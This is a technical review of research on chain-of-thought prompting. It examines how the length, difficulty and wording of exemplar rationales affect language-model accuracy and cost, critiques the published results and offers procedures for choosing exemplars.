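The most cited case for longer rationales comes from Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 rewrite exemplars to include up to five extra kinds of step:

- **Think about the word.** The rationale picks out the question's key words and comments on each. For a question about taking a taxi from Tokyo to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, it considers Tokyo, the taxi and the museum in turn.
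- **Read the question again.** The rationale restates what the question asks before calculating anything.
- **Repeat the state.** After each event, the rationale repeats how things now stand, such as "coin is heads up".
- **Self-verification.** The rationale checks the answer against something known. Four names, for example, must give four last letters.
- **Make an equation.** The rationale names the unknown and writes an equation for it.

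Jin and colleagues counted each addition as one step, however many sentences it took. They tested the prompts on GPT-3.5-turbo-1106, an OpenAI chat model, starting from either hand-written exemplars or ones generated by Auto-CoT. Auto-CoT is a program that groups the test questions by similarity, picks varied ones and has the model write the rationales. They also tried a prompt with no exemplars, adding "you must think more steps" to "Let's think step by step".

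These are their accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions, and SingleEq is a subset of MAWPS.

| Dataset | Hand-written | With added steps | Automatic | With added steps | No exemplars | Told to think more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 93.5 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 97.2 | 91.5 | 95.2 |
| GSM8K | 64.7 | 70.1 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 64.1 | 76.1 |
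| AQuA | 55.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 55.6 | 62.1 |
| SingleEq | 92.1 | 89.0 | 92.0 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| SVAMP | 82.3 | 85.2 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| StrategyQA | 65.3 | 68.9 | 65.3 | 70.3 | 58.3 | 72.6 |
| Last letters | 75.0 | 77.8 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Coin flip | 92.7 | 97.3 | 93.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |

Jin and colleagues write that adding reasoning steps improved accuracy on all datasets, but their table shows drops of 3.1 points on SingleEq with the hand-written exemplars, and of 1.0 on AQuA and 2.3 on last letters with the automatic ones. They also write that accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with up to six added steps. That might still be true in these cases if GPT-4's rewriting lowered accuracy at first, but the finished exemplars did worse than the ones they replaced.

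These losses are stronger evidence because the table's method of selection favours the longer prompts. It reports the best score from several step counts for each dataset, and Jin and colleagues mention no separate validation questions for choosing the count. If six step counts were equally good and item-level noise gave each score a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the best would beat the average by about 1.1 points. This could explain some of the small gains in the table, but not the gains of 5.4 and 13.0 points on GSM8K.

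The large gains are probably real, but length may not be their cause. A rule that four names must produce four letters adds useful information about the task, and writing an equation is a different way to solve a problem. The rewritten automatic exemplars also contain text by GPT-4, a stronger model than the one that wrote the originals. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger author can help by itself.

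The prompt without exemplars avoids these objections because it adds only a request for more steps. It raised GSM8K accuracy by 12.0 points, almost as much as the extended automatic exemplars did, and it beat every other prompt in the table on StrategyQA. It made no difference on three of the datasets. With a chat model, asking for longer reasoning is worth trying before rewriting eight rationales.

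Jin and colleagues also tested shorter rationales by picking two consecutive sentences at random and having GPT-4 merge them without losing information. They report that accuracy fell to about the level of "the zero-shot method", but don't specify which of their two zero-shot baselines they mean. On GSM8K, the model scored 30.4% when it answered directly and 64.1% when told to think step by step, so the fall from 64.7% could have been about 34 points or about 0.6 points.

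### Exemplars with errors in them

Jin and colleagues also put one error into every exemplar. In one exemplar, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38, and the altered rationale contains the equation 10 + 8 = 48. These errors had little effect on arithmetic but hurt performance more on tasks like coin flip. Jin and colleagues conclude that a rationale's length matters more than its accuracy.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The sentence after the faulty equation gives the correct one, 10 + 38 = 48, and the exemplar ends with the right answer. In the other tasks, the error is in the conclusion. The Tokyo exemplar ends by saying that the taxi ride is possible, and a last-letter exemplar gives three letters for four names. The position of the error could explain why performance dropped less on arithmetic. To compare the effects of length and accuracy, an experimenter would have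 to vary both, using long and short versions of correct and incorrect rationales. The result does show that one error in an intermediate calculation is unlikely to ruin an arithmetic prompt.

In a more informative test, they changed the numbers in the exemplars so that question and rationale no longer matched. In one exemplar, Wendy uploads 66 pictures and puts 89 of them into one album, and the rationale starts from 54 pictures. With altered exemplars, adding steps still raised GSM8K accuracy from 62.1% to 69.6% for the hand-written set and from 63.5% to 75.2% for the automatic one. The model seems to have learned the pattern of steps even where the arithmetic made no sense. Sensible numbers still helped a little, since all eight scores on GSM8K and MultiArith were 0.4 to 3.6 points lower with altered exemplars than with intact ones.

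### How the length of an example can affect the answer

The usual explanation has two parts. A model continues a text in the style it has seen so far, so long rationales lead to long solutions. A longer solution gives the model more computation, because the model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token. The model can also write down intermediate results and use them later.

There is good evidence that current reasoning models imitate the length of the earlier reasoning in their context. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, Hristov (2026) rewrote models' earlier reasoning more compactly partway through a multi-stage task. The rest of the text stayed the same and included no instruction to be brief. Each model then continued from both the original and the compact version. Across six models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.1, the later reasoning was shorter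 after the compact version in 151 of 172 comparisons, with median reductions of 20% to 50% depending on the model. The models succeeded in 165 of 174 runs with the original version and 166 with the compact one.

Hristov also tried paraphrases of about the same length as the original. These barely changed the length of later reasoning (a median increase of 0.7%), so rewording alone does not seem to shorten it. But the paraphrases reduced successes from 68 to 59 out of 69. A rewrite by another model can evidently do harm even when it keeps the original length, which is another reason to be careful with exemplars that GPT-4 has rewritten. The earlier reasoning in this experiment was the model's own work on the same task, so exemplars about other questions may have a weaker influence.

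Some models imitate exemplars more closely than others. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same short exemplars for judging whether sentences about sports are plausible. GPT-4o answered in 29 tokens on average and Claude in 189.

Instructions about length have uneven effects too. When *SEER* (2025) asked reasoning models to be as concise as possible, gpt-oss-20b cut its reasoning by more than half on a programming test, but other models responded much less. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the length by using exemplars of three levels of complexity rather than asking for a set number of steps, because models follow such requests poorly and may pad their solutions.

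Extra computation helps only if the model writes something useful. Rows of dots, which had not helped LaMDA on GSM8K, lowered its accuracy on SVAMP and MAWPS by 1.5 to 1.9 points. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), models counted down from a number or recited Shakespeare before answering, and their accuracy fell as this filler got longer. Adding remarks that don't help solve the problem is therefore a poor way to lengthen a rationale.

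### Very short rationales on newer models

Xu and colleagues kept the questions from the original exemplars and rewrote the rationales by hand as brief notes. For a question about how many lollipops Jason gave away if he started with 20 and has 12 left, the note is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". They also told the models to use at most five words per step, so both the instruction and the rationales changed. The table compares these notes with the ordinary rationales. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then the average number of output tokens.

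| Task | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, draft | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ordinary | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 / 205 | 91.1 / 44 | 95.8 / 190 | 91.4 / 40 |
| Dates | 90.2 / 76 | 88.1 / 30 | 87.0 / 173 | 89.7 / 31 |
| Sports | 95.9 / 29 | 98.3 / 15 | 93.2 / 189 | 97.3 / 14 |
| Coin flip | 100 / 52 | 100 / 17 | 100 / 135 | 100 / 19 |

Xu and colleagues say this matches or surpasses ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. That is fair for the sports and coin-flip questions, but on GSM8K the share of wrong answers roughly doubled, from 4.6% to 8.9% for GPT-4o and from 4.2% to 8.6% for Claude. Concise rationales similarly did worse on GSM8K and slightly better on easier questions with LaMDA in 2022.

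Exemplars matter for this style. With the five-word instruction but no exemplars, GPT-4o scored 84.4% on GSM8K and Claude scored 65.5%, compared with 94.8% and 90.4% for ordinary step-by-step prompts without exemplars. The outputs averaged about 75 tokens, longer than with draft exemplars. Xu and colleagues suspect that few such notes appear in training data, so models need examples of them.

Small models lost much more accuracy. On GSM8K, drafts lowered Qwen2.5 3B from 59.1% to 43.1% and Llama 3.2 3B from 70.7% to 52.5%.

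An earlier experiment found a similar difference between a weaker and a stronger model. In *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, Renze and Guven (2024) shortened the rationale of a single exemplar and added the instruction "Be concise". On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten tests, this cut the length of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's outputs by about half without significantly changing overall accuracy. On the two mathematics tests, however, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 27.69%, while GPT-4's stayed about the same.

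One possible reason is that each question requires a minimum amount of reasoning. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that a model tends to solve a question only when its reasoning exceeds a certain length, which varies by question. Short exemplars would then cause failures only on questions that need longer reasoning.

### When reasoning is too long

Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to go wrong. Wu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model of a problem that needs $T$ additions, split evenly over $N$ steps. Leaving out a constant factor, the probability of a correct answer is

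$$A(N) = \left[\left(1 - \frac{T}{NM}\right)\left(1 - \frac{T}{C}\right)\right]^N$$

The first bracket is the chance of calculating a step correctly. This chance rises as steps get smaller, and a larger $M$ means a more capable model. The second bracket is the chance of setting the step up correctly, where $C$ is the longest problem the model could handle. Every step has to succeed, so the product is raised to the power $N$.

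Suppose a problem requires 12 additions, and each step has a 2% chance of being set up wrongly. A weak model with $M = 15$ succeeds 20% of the time in one step, 38% in four or five steps, and 34% in twelve. A stronger model with $M = 30$ does best with two steps, at 61%, and falls to 52% with twelve. The best number of steps is therefore smaller for the stronger model. It also grows as the problem gets longer.

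Wu and colleagues then trained small models on sums and used a special token to set the size of each step. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Because the problems stayed the same, this is clean evidence that steps can be too small. But these models had learned to add in steps of every size and, unlike reasoning models, could not correct their mistakes.

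Their evidence from ordinary language models is harder to interpret. They generated 60 solutions to each of 30 hard MATH questions per model and counted non-empty lines as steps. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 4 for the 72B version. The 72B model's accuracy was up to 40 points lower at the longest length than at the best one. However, the length groups contained different questions, and hard questions tend to produce long solutions, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty. The exemplars that Wu and colleagues used to vary the length also differed in complexity, not just in wording.

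*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also warns that models write more on the questions they get wrong, probably because those questions are harder. Comparing several solutions to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) made this comparison with reasoning models. On mathematics, the shortest solution was more accurate than a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average, depending on the model. Across all the benchmarks, the longest was less accurate by 5.4 to 18.8 points. Even here, a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case forcing it to stop early would not correct the mistake.

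Other work also finds a best length, though not for every problem. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length across various models and tasks. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts, like Wu and colleagues, that the best length shrinks as models improve, but finds no clear best length on the hardest AIME problems. The unit of length also matters, since Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models' accuracy rose with the number of steps but fell with the number of tokens, because some steps contained long stretches of rechecking.

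### What longer rationales cost

Services usually charge separately for input and output tokens. Suppose a prompt has $k$ exemplars, each rationale grows by $\Delta$ tokens, and the model's output grows by a fraction $\lambda$ of that. With prices $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ per token, each question costs an extra

$$\Delta\,(k\,c_{\text{in}} + \lambda\,c_{\text{out}})$$

If the prompt has eight exemplars, output costs twice as much per token as input, and imitation is full ($\lambda = 1$), then four fifths of the extra cost comes from the input. With self-consistency, if the service charges for the prompt once and generates 40 solutions, ten elevenths of the extra cost comes from the output.

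In Renze and Guven's experiment, halving GPT-4's output reduced the total cost of 1,000 questions by only 23%, from $26.90 to $20.58, because the prompts accounted for most of the cost.

### A rule for setting the length

The reasoning should use one short sentence for each calculation or inference, name the quantity it finds, and leave out anything that only repeats the question. This is close to the style of the original eight exemplars. The reasoning should include a check or a restatement of the current state only where that would catch mistakes the model makes.

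The next step is to write a shorter and a longer version of the same rationales and test all three versions on the same validation questions, with the same instruction and a generous limit on output length. *GRAD* (2025) cut outputs off at 256 tokens, and many responses to longer exemplars ended before the model had finished. A limit like that penalises long rationales regardless of their quality. It helps to record output tokens as well as accuracy, because the model may not copy the new length. If the accuracies differ by no more than the noise, the shortest version is preferable. Brevity is likely to be safer for a strong model on easy questions than for a small model on multi-step arithmetic.

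If the shorter version is cheaper but less accurate, dividing the output tokens saved per question by the accuracy lost gives the tokens saved per additional wrong answer. On GSM8K, drafts reduced GPT-4o's output by 161 tokens per question and its accuracy by 4.3 points, which saved about 3,700 output tokens per additional wrong answer. For Qwen2.5 3B, the figure was about 1,200. The shorter rationales are worth using if the input and output tokens saved per additional wrong answer cost more than a correct answer is worth.

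## Choosing how hard the example questions should be

A writer can also replace the exemplar questions with harder ones, which usually need longer rationales. Later results showed that harder exemplars help on hard test questions but can lower accuracy on easy ones, although early results had suggested they were better in general. The best choice therefore depends on the questions the prompt will be used for.

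### Picking the exemplars with the most steps

In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) used as exemplars the eight training questions whose written solutions had the most steps, counting each line as one step. On GSM8K, these exemplars averaged 9.0 steps, against 3.4 for the original eight and 2.8 for random training questions. Their idea was that hard problems contain easier ones, so a model shown a hard problem also sees the easier ones. Where a dataset had no written solutions, they picked the longest questions and wrote the rationales by hand.

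The table shows percent accuracy with greedy decoding. MathQA is a set of math questions with rather unreliable written solutions. The first model is a version of GPT-3.

| Model | Exemplars | GSM8K | MultiArith | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Original eight | 48.1 | 90.8 | 30.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | Random | 49.7 | 89.5 | 34.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | Hard | 55.4 | 94.2 | 36.0 |
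| code-davinci-002 | Original eight | 61.0 | 95.8 | 29.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | Random | 60.4 | 97.3 | 40.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | Hard | 66.6 | 95.8 | 47.3 |

On GSM8K, hard exemplars beat the original eight by 7.3 and 5.6 points, or about 96 and 74 questions. The largest gain in the table is 18.0 points on MathQA, but only 6.8 of those points are attributable to difficulty. The original eight don't come from MathQA, and randomly chosen MathQA exemplars already beat them by 11.2 points.

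Hard exemplars also did well outside mathematics. On a set of 146 questions about penguins, they beat easy exemplars by 18.5 points with text-davinci-002 and by 11.0 with code-davinci-002. On StrategyQA, they beat easy exemplars by 5.9 points with text-davinci-002 but trailed them by 0.5 with code-davinci-002.

Small models gained almost nothing from hard exemplars. Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, scored 21.0% on GSM8K with either hard or random exemplars and 19.5% with the original eight. On MultiArith, both small models that Fu and colleagues tried scored slightly lower with hard exemplars than with the original eight.

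Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Prompting*, found a similar gain on GSM8K with a later version of GPT-3. They had the model write its reasoning as a short program, which a computer then ran. Eight hard training exemplars gave 77.0% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for the original eight. But four random GSM8K exemplars gave 73.1%, so again part of the gain came from using questions from the same dataset.

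### Voting among the longest answers

Fu and colleagues applied the same preference to self-consistency. They sampled 50 solutions to each question and took a majority vote among only those with the most steps. Results were best when they kept 30 to 40 solutions. They reasoned that short solutions are more likely to rely on shortcuts.

Letting only the longest solutions vote added little to the benefit of hard exemplars. Compared with letting all 50 solutions vote, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 71.5% to 72.6% with text-davinci-002 (about 15 more questions) and from 82.6% to 82.9% with code-davinci-002 (about 4 more). Letting only the shortest solutions vote did worse than letting all of them vote. With reasoning models, however, the shortest solution to a question tends to be more accurate than a random one, so the preference for long solutions probably shouldn't be applied to them.

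### Whether the number of steps explains the gain

Eight hard exemplars also make the prompt longer and increase its total number of steps, and either change could have raised accuracy. Fu and colleagues tested both explanations, using 200 validation questions per dataset to save money. The GSM8K results follow.

| Prompt | Exemplars | Steps in total | Characters per step | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
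| Most steps | 8 | 72 | 74 | 58.5 |
| Many easy exemplars | 24 | 72 | not reported | 51 |
| Longest text | 8 | 59 | 112 | 57 |
| Short steps | 8 | 72 | 36 | 51.0 |

The 24 easy exemplars, with three steps each, scored 7.5 points below the eight nine-step ones, although both sets had the same total number of steps. The gap is 15 questions out of 200, which favours hard exemplars but is close to what chance could produce. Chance could explain a gap of about 13 questions if the two prompts disagreed on 20% of the questions, and about 15 if they disagreed on 30%.

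The longest prompt had 50% more text than the nine-step prompt but did no better. On GSM8K, however, it was only three questions behind, and its exemplars were also hard, averaging more than seven steps. The MathQA result is firmer, since the longest prompt scored 31% and the prompt with the most steps scored 42.5%, a gap of 23 questions.

The exemplars in the last row of the table had nine steps each, but the steps were about half as long, and accuracy fell as far as it did with the easy exemplars. Fu and colleagues therefore conclude that the number of steps per exemplar matters most, provided each step has a moderate length.

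These tests all change the questions, so they can't separate the effect of a harder question from the effect of the longer rationale that comes with it. Jin and colleagues also raised GSM8K accuracy by adding steps to the rationales without changing the questions, which suggests that longer rationales account for some of the gain from harder questions.

There is weaker evidence for using question length to measure difficulty when a dataset has no written solutions. On the GSM8K validation set, prompts whose examples had short, medium and long questions scored 49.0%, 51.0% and 52.5%, a difference of only seven questions between the lowest and highest scores.

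### What happens on easy questions

Shum and colleagues compared the original eight exemplars with eight nine-step exemplars on the full GSM8K test set, and grouped the correct answers by the number of steps each question needs. Their results, in percent, also include a set of exemplars of varied difficulty that their selection program picked.

| Steps needed | Questions | Original eight | Nine-step | Selected mix |
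|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 82.5 | 69.6 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 370 | 71.6 | 62.7 | 72.4 |
| 4 | 298 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 174 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 63.2 |
| 6 or more | 151 | 25.8 | 40.4 | 35.1 |
| All | 1,319 | 61.8 | 59.4 | 68.2 |

With the nine-step exemplars, the model answered 75 fewer questions correctly than with the original eight exemplars among questions with two or three steps, and 44 more among the rest. Both differences are far too large for chance, which would explain gaps of only about 29 and 27 questions even if the two prompts gave different results on 30% of each group. The overall loss of 31 questions is much less certain, since chance could produce it if the prompts gave different results on 20% of the test set.

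Fu and colleagues contradict themselves about which questions hard exemplars help with. According to their text, hard exemplars only match easy ones on hard questions, and their gains are clearer on questions with fewer steps. According to the caption of the accompanying figure, easy exemplars do better on GSM8K questions with up to three steps, and hard exemplars do better on harder ones. The counts from Shum and colleagues agree with the caption. According to the same caption, easy exemplars have no advantage on MathQA, even on easy questions, so hard exemplars may not do worse on easy questions in every dataset.

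The two papers also report different overall results. Nine-step exemplars scored 66.6% with code-davinci-002 in one paper but 59.4% in the other, which used the same model for most of its follow-up tests. The original eight exemplars scored nearly the same in both, at 61.0% and 61.8%.

Each team tested one set of nine-step exemplars, and the sets were probably different. In Li and colleagues' grid, GSM8K accuracy varied across random exemplar sets with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so two sets typically differ by about 3 points. The choice of set could therefore explain some of the 7.2-point gap, but probably not all of it.

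The teams may mean different things by nine steps. Fu and colleagues count an average of 3.4 steps in the original eight exemplars, while Shum and colleagues say that none has more than three. An exemplar about hotel rooms in the selected mix counts as three steps but contains only one written calculation, 9 × 10 = 90.

Shum and colleagues also cut outputs off at 256 tokens, which could lower the score of a prompt that leads to long solutions. But the cutoff should lower scores most on hard questions, where the nine-step prompt did well.

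One likely reason hard exemplars hurt performance on easy questions is that the model imitates them. Fu and colleagues found that hard exemplars made the model's solutions longer, and each unnecessary step is another chance to make a mistake. The model may also copy a method that the question doesn't need. *AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that Qwen2.5 7B solved by trying small numbers. When given exemplars that used equations, the model stopped trying numbers after one failure, set up equations instead and got the answer wrong.

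### Weighting the results by the expected questions

When one prompt is better on easy questions and another on hard ones, the winner depends on the proportions. Suppose prompt A solves 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and prompt B solves 74% and 52%. If a share $w$ of the test questions is easy, the overall accuracies in percent are

$$A = 80w + 40(1-w), \qquad B = 74w + 52(1-w)$$

The difference is $A - B = 18w - 12$, so A scores higher when more than two thirds of the questions are easy. If half the questions are easy, B scores 63% and A scores 60%. If 80% are easy, A scores 72% and B scores 69.6%.

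In general, if the hard exemplars lose $e$ points on easy questions and gain $h$ points on hard ones, the two prompts tie when the easy share is

$$w^* = \frac{h}{e+h}$$

The same formula applies to the GSM8K counts if questions of up to three steps are treated as easy. With the original eight exemplars, the model solved 76.7% of the easy questions and 45.1% of the hard ones. With the nine-step exemplars, it solved 65.9% and 52.2%. Switching to the nine-step exemplars therefore lost 10.8 points on easy questions and gained 7.1 on hard ones, so the two sets would tie if about 40% of the questions were easy. The original eight came out ahead because 53% of GSM8K questions are easy. On a harder benchmark, the nine-step exemplars could have come out ahead with the same accuracy on each type of question.

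### Mixing easy and hard exemplars

The selected mix beat both other prompts overall, by 6.4 and 8.8 points. It matched the original eight on easy questions and did much better on questions with four or five steps. The mix solved 899 questions, while switching perfectly between the other two prompts, with the original eight for every question of up to three steps and the nine-step exemplars for the rest, would have solved 859, or 65.1%.

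This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, though, because the selection program had searched for exemplars that worked well on GSM8K, and the model had written their rationales. Nobody searched for the best nine-step set in the same way. Shum and colleagues report that random picks from the same pool of exemplars beat the original eight on GSM8K on average, so part of the gain probably comes from the pool.

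The paper describes the mix in one place as exemplars with two to six steps, averaging 4, and in another as exemplars with three to eight steps, averaging 5.4. The eight exemplars printed in the appendix have 4, 3, 8, 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5 steps, which fits the second description. The first may refer to another run of the program.

The discrepancy matters because Shum and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops when the exemplars and the question need different numbers of steps. If the printed set produced the results, the model solved two-step questions as well with it as with the original eight exemplars, even though the printed set has no two-step exemplars. A mismatch in steps would then not be enough to lower accuracy. Exemplars with five or six steps may be close enough to easy questions, while those with nine steps have too many.

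*Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* provides a more controlled comparison. For each test question, its method lists the operations needed to solve it and looks for training examples whose operations match the first part of that list, so an exemplar can be as hard as the question but not harder. The researchers tried four ways of choosing among the matches, both with the exemplars sorted from easy to hard and with them in random order. These are Llama 3 8B's accuracies in percent, with the average taken over five datasets.

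| Exemplars chosen | GSM8K, sorted | GSM8K, random order | Average, sorted | Average, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest first | 79.5 | 78.8 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Hardest first | 77.9 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| At random | 80.2 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| At most one per difficulty level | 81.1 | 80.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 |

The one-per-level mix did best when sorted, and it used an average of 2.7 exemplars per question, while the other three methods used six or more. But in random order it had the lowest average of the four. Much of its gain from sorting came from the two smallest datasets, which have 254 and 229 test questions. Sorting added about 12 or 13 correct answers on each. On GSM8K, it added one percentage point, also about 13 correct answers.

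The mix beat the hardest-first set on GSM8K both when sorted and in random order, though by only 0.5 points in random order. Randomly chosen exemplars also did reasonably well, perhaps because they usually include several levels of difficulty. The evidence for avoiding exemplars of a single difficulty is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of choosing them.

Other work also supports mixing easy and hard examples. *Tailored Teaching with Balanced Difficulty* (2025) studied questions that combine text and images, and measured difficulty by how uncertain the model was. A balance of easy and hard examples worked better than all-easy or all-hard sets, though the all-hard set came fairly close. Vu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, divided the training examples into difficulty levels and picked from each, going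 from easy to hard. They report that this helped most on challenging problems.

Exemplars can also vary by topic. Shao and colleagues grouped model-written examples by similarity and took the hardest from each group. In two tests on GSM8K, this scored 0.6 and 1.0 points higher than taking the hardest examples overall. When they chose from the GSM8K training set instead, both methods scored 77.0%.

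### Matching the exemplars to the question or the model

An application can also choose different exemplars for each question. He et al. had GPT-4o-mini label the skills that a question needs, such as factoring or unit conversion, and picked one training example for each skill. They compared these skill-matched exemplars with a fixed set and random ones. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K, in percent.

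| Exemplars | Easy questions | Difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 96.3 | 45.2 |
| Random | 90.6 | 46.1 |
| Skill-matched | 83.2 | 48.0 |

Comparing skill-matched exemplars with the fixed set exaggerates the harm they do on easy questions. A scoring model labelled a question easy if it accepted the answer the small model gave with the fixed exemplars, so the fixed set was bound to do well on that group. Random exemplars are a fairer baseline, and skill-matched exemplars scored 7.4 points lower than them on easy questions and 1.9 points higher on difficult ones.

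A second test avoids the problem by measuring difficulty without any exemplars. He and colleagues grouped MATH questions by how many attempts Qwen2.5 3B needed to get one right answer. Skill-matched exemplars did worse than fixed ones on questions that took one or two attempts, and better on the rest. The differences were smaller when the researchers grouped questions by MATH's human-assigned difficulty levels. Difficulty for the model is evidently a better guide to choosing exemplars than human ratings are.

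Their method, AdaptMI, keeps the fixed exemplars for easy questions and uses skill-matched ones for difficult questions. This raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy on MATH from 52.8% to 56.4%. A majority vote over five answers with the fixed exemplars reached 56.9% without the scoring model that AdaptMI uses. That model has 8 billion parameters, more than any of the five models it was meant to help.

Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, tried to predict which questions benefit from exemplars at all. They divided questions into those a model solves unaided, those it solves only with exemplars, and those it fails either way. For model $i$ and question $j$, they estimate the chance of a correct answer as

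$$P = \sigma(\theta_i \cdot \alpha_j - d_j + g\,\theta^c_i \cdot \alpha^c_j)$$

Here $d_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $\theta_i \cdot \alpha_j$ measures how well the model's skills fit the question. The last term is how much exemplars help, with $g = 1$ if the prompt has them and $g = 0$ if it doesn't. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Using exemplars only where the formula predicted a benefit gave similar or better accuracy with less compute.

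Cui and Sachan used the correct answer to each question to find its ideal exemplars. On GSM8K and an opinion classification task, these beat the exemplars most similar to the question by about 20 points on average. A prompt writer, who doesn't have that answer, can achieve little of that gain.

*Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) also varies the search effort by question. Its system predicts how difficult a question is, then draws random exemplars and has a small judging model accept or reject them, up to a limit that depends on the predicted difficulty. If the system predicts that it will fail a question anyway, it skips the search and uses random exemplars.

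The right difficulty may also depend on the model, but the evidence is thin. *MedErrBench* (2026) tested three models on finding and correcting errors in Chinese medical texts. On most measures, medium exemplars worked best for Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro and hard ones for Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-V3 did best with easy exemplars when correcting errors, but difficulty hardly mattered when it only had to locate them. *MedErrBench* suggests that hard exemplars helped Gemini more because the task was harder for it.

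Chung and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, that exemplars should be easy for the model to understand. Their evidence is that weaker models did best with rationales the models had written themselves. This evidence concerns the wording and reasoning of the exemplars more than the difficulty of their questions, so both ideas could be right. However, small models did not gain from nine-step exemplars, which fits Chung and colleagues' idea better.

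### A procedure for choosing the mix

1. Collect a sample of the questions the prompt will face. Let the model try each one several times without exemplars, and call a question easy if it usually succeeds. If that costs too much, count the calculations in the solution. Note the share of easy questions.
2. Write or select three kinds of set: easy, hard, and mixed with one or two exemplars from each level. Keep the number of exemplars, the style and the source of the questions the same. Make at least two sets of each kind, because a single set may be unusually good or bad.
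3. Avoid exemplars much harder than the hardest expected questions.
4. Test every set on validation questions, with enough easy and hard ones to measure each group separately. The validation set doesn't need the same proportions as the real questions.
5. Weight the two accuracies by the expected shares and compare the totals. Also calculate the easy share at which the two best sets tie.
6. If the expected share is close to the tie, or likely to change, use the mixed set unless it is clearly worse.
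7. Consider separate prompts for easy and hard questions only if a cheap test can tell them apart, and compare the result with a majority vote at the same cost.

The number of questions in step 4 matters because the tie depends on two differences, and both are noisy. With 100 easy and 100 hard questions, prompt A leads by 6 questions on the easy ones and prompt B leads by 12 on the hard ones. If only one of the two prompts gets the right answer on 20% of the questions in each group, chance could explain a gap of about 9, so only B's lead would be convincing. With 400 of each, the leads would be 24 and 48 and chance could explain about 18, so both would be convincing.

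## Choosing the wording and format of the reasoning

Two people can write different rationales of about the same length for the same calculation. One may join the steps with "so" while the other puts each step on its own line, and they may solve the problem in different ways. In arithmetic, such differences usually change accuracy by a few points, but on some tasks with only two or three possible answers, they have changed it by 20 points or more. Few experiments change only the words, so these results are hard to turn into advice about style.

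### Three writers and the same questions

The rationales that Wei and colleagues collected from writers B and C show how much accuracy depends on the writer. B and C, both co-authors of the paper, worked independently and were told only to write down the steps that lead to the answer. The table gives LaMDA 137B's accuracy in percent, averaged over five orders of the exemplars.

| Task | No rationales | Original writer | Writer B | Writer C |
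|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| SVAMP | 29.5 | 36.7 | 35.2 | 37.5 |
| ASDiv | 40.1 | 46.6 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| MAWPS | 43.2 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 60.1 |
| Dates | 21.5 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Sports | 59.5 | 85.8 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 5.8 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 68.1 |
| Coin flip | 49.0 | 99.6 | 77.5 | 71.4 |

Every writer's rationales beat the prompt without rationales on every task here, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the method does not depend on a particular linguistic style. How well it works still depends on the writer, with a gap between the best and worst of 2.2 to 3.3 points on the arithmetic benchmarks, 10.4 on sports and 28.2 on coin flips. The best writer also varies by task. C's rationales scored highest on all four arithmetic benchmarks but lowest on dates, last letters and coin flips.

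The arithmetic rationales differ in method and length as well as wording. In one exemplar, Shawn has five toys and gets two from each parent. The original writer says that two toys each makes 4 more, then adds 5 + 4 = 9. B writes out 2 × 2 = 4 first. C uses a different method, adding the mother's toys to reach 7 and then the father's to reach 9. C also tends to write more, for instance explaining that the difference between two numbers of trees must be the number planted. C's lead on GSM8K could come from the wording, the methods or the extra length.

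Wei and colleagues also tried three random sets of eight exemplars from the GSM8K training data, with solutions written by crowdworkers. These scored 12.6%, 12.7% and 12.6% on GSM8K, lower than the prompts by any of the paper's own three writers, even though the questions came from the benchmark. The questions changed along with the writers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording either.

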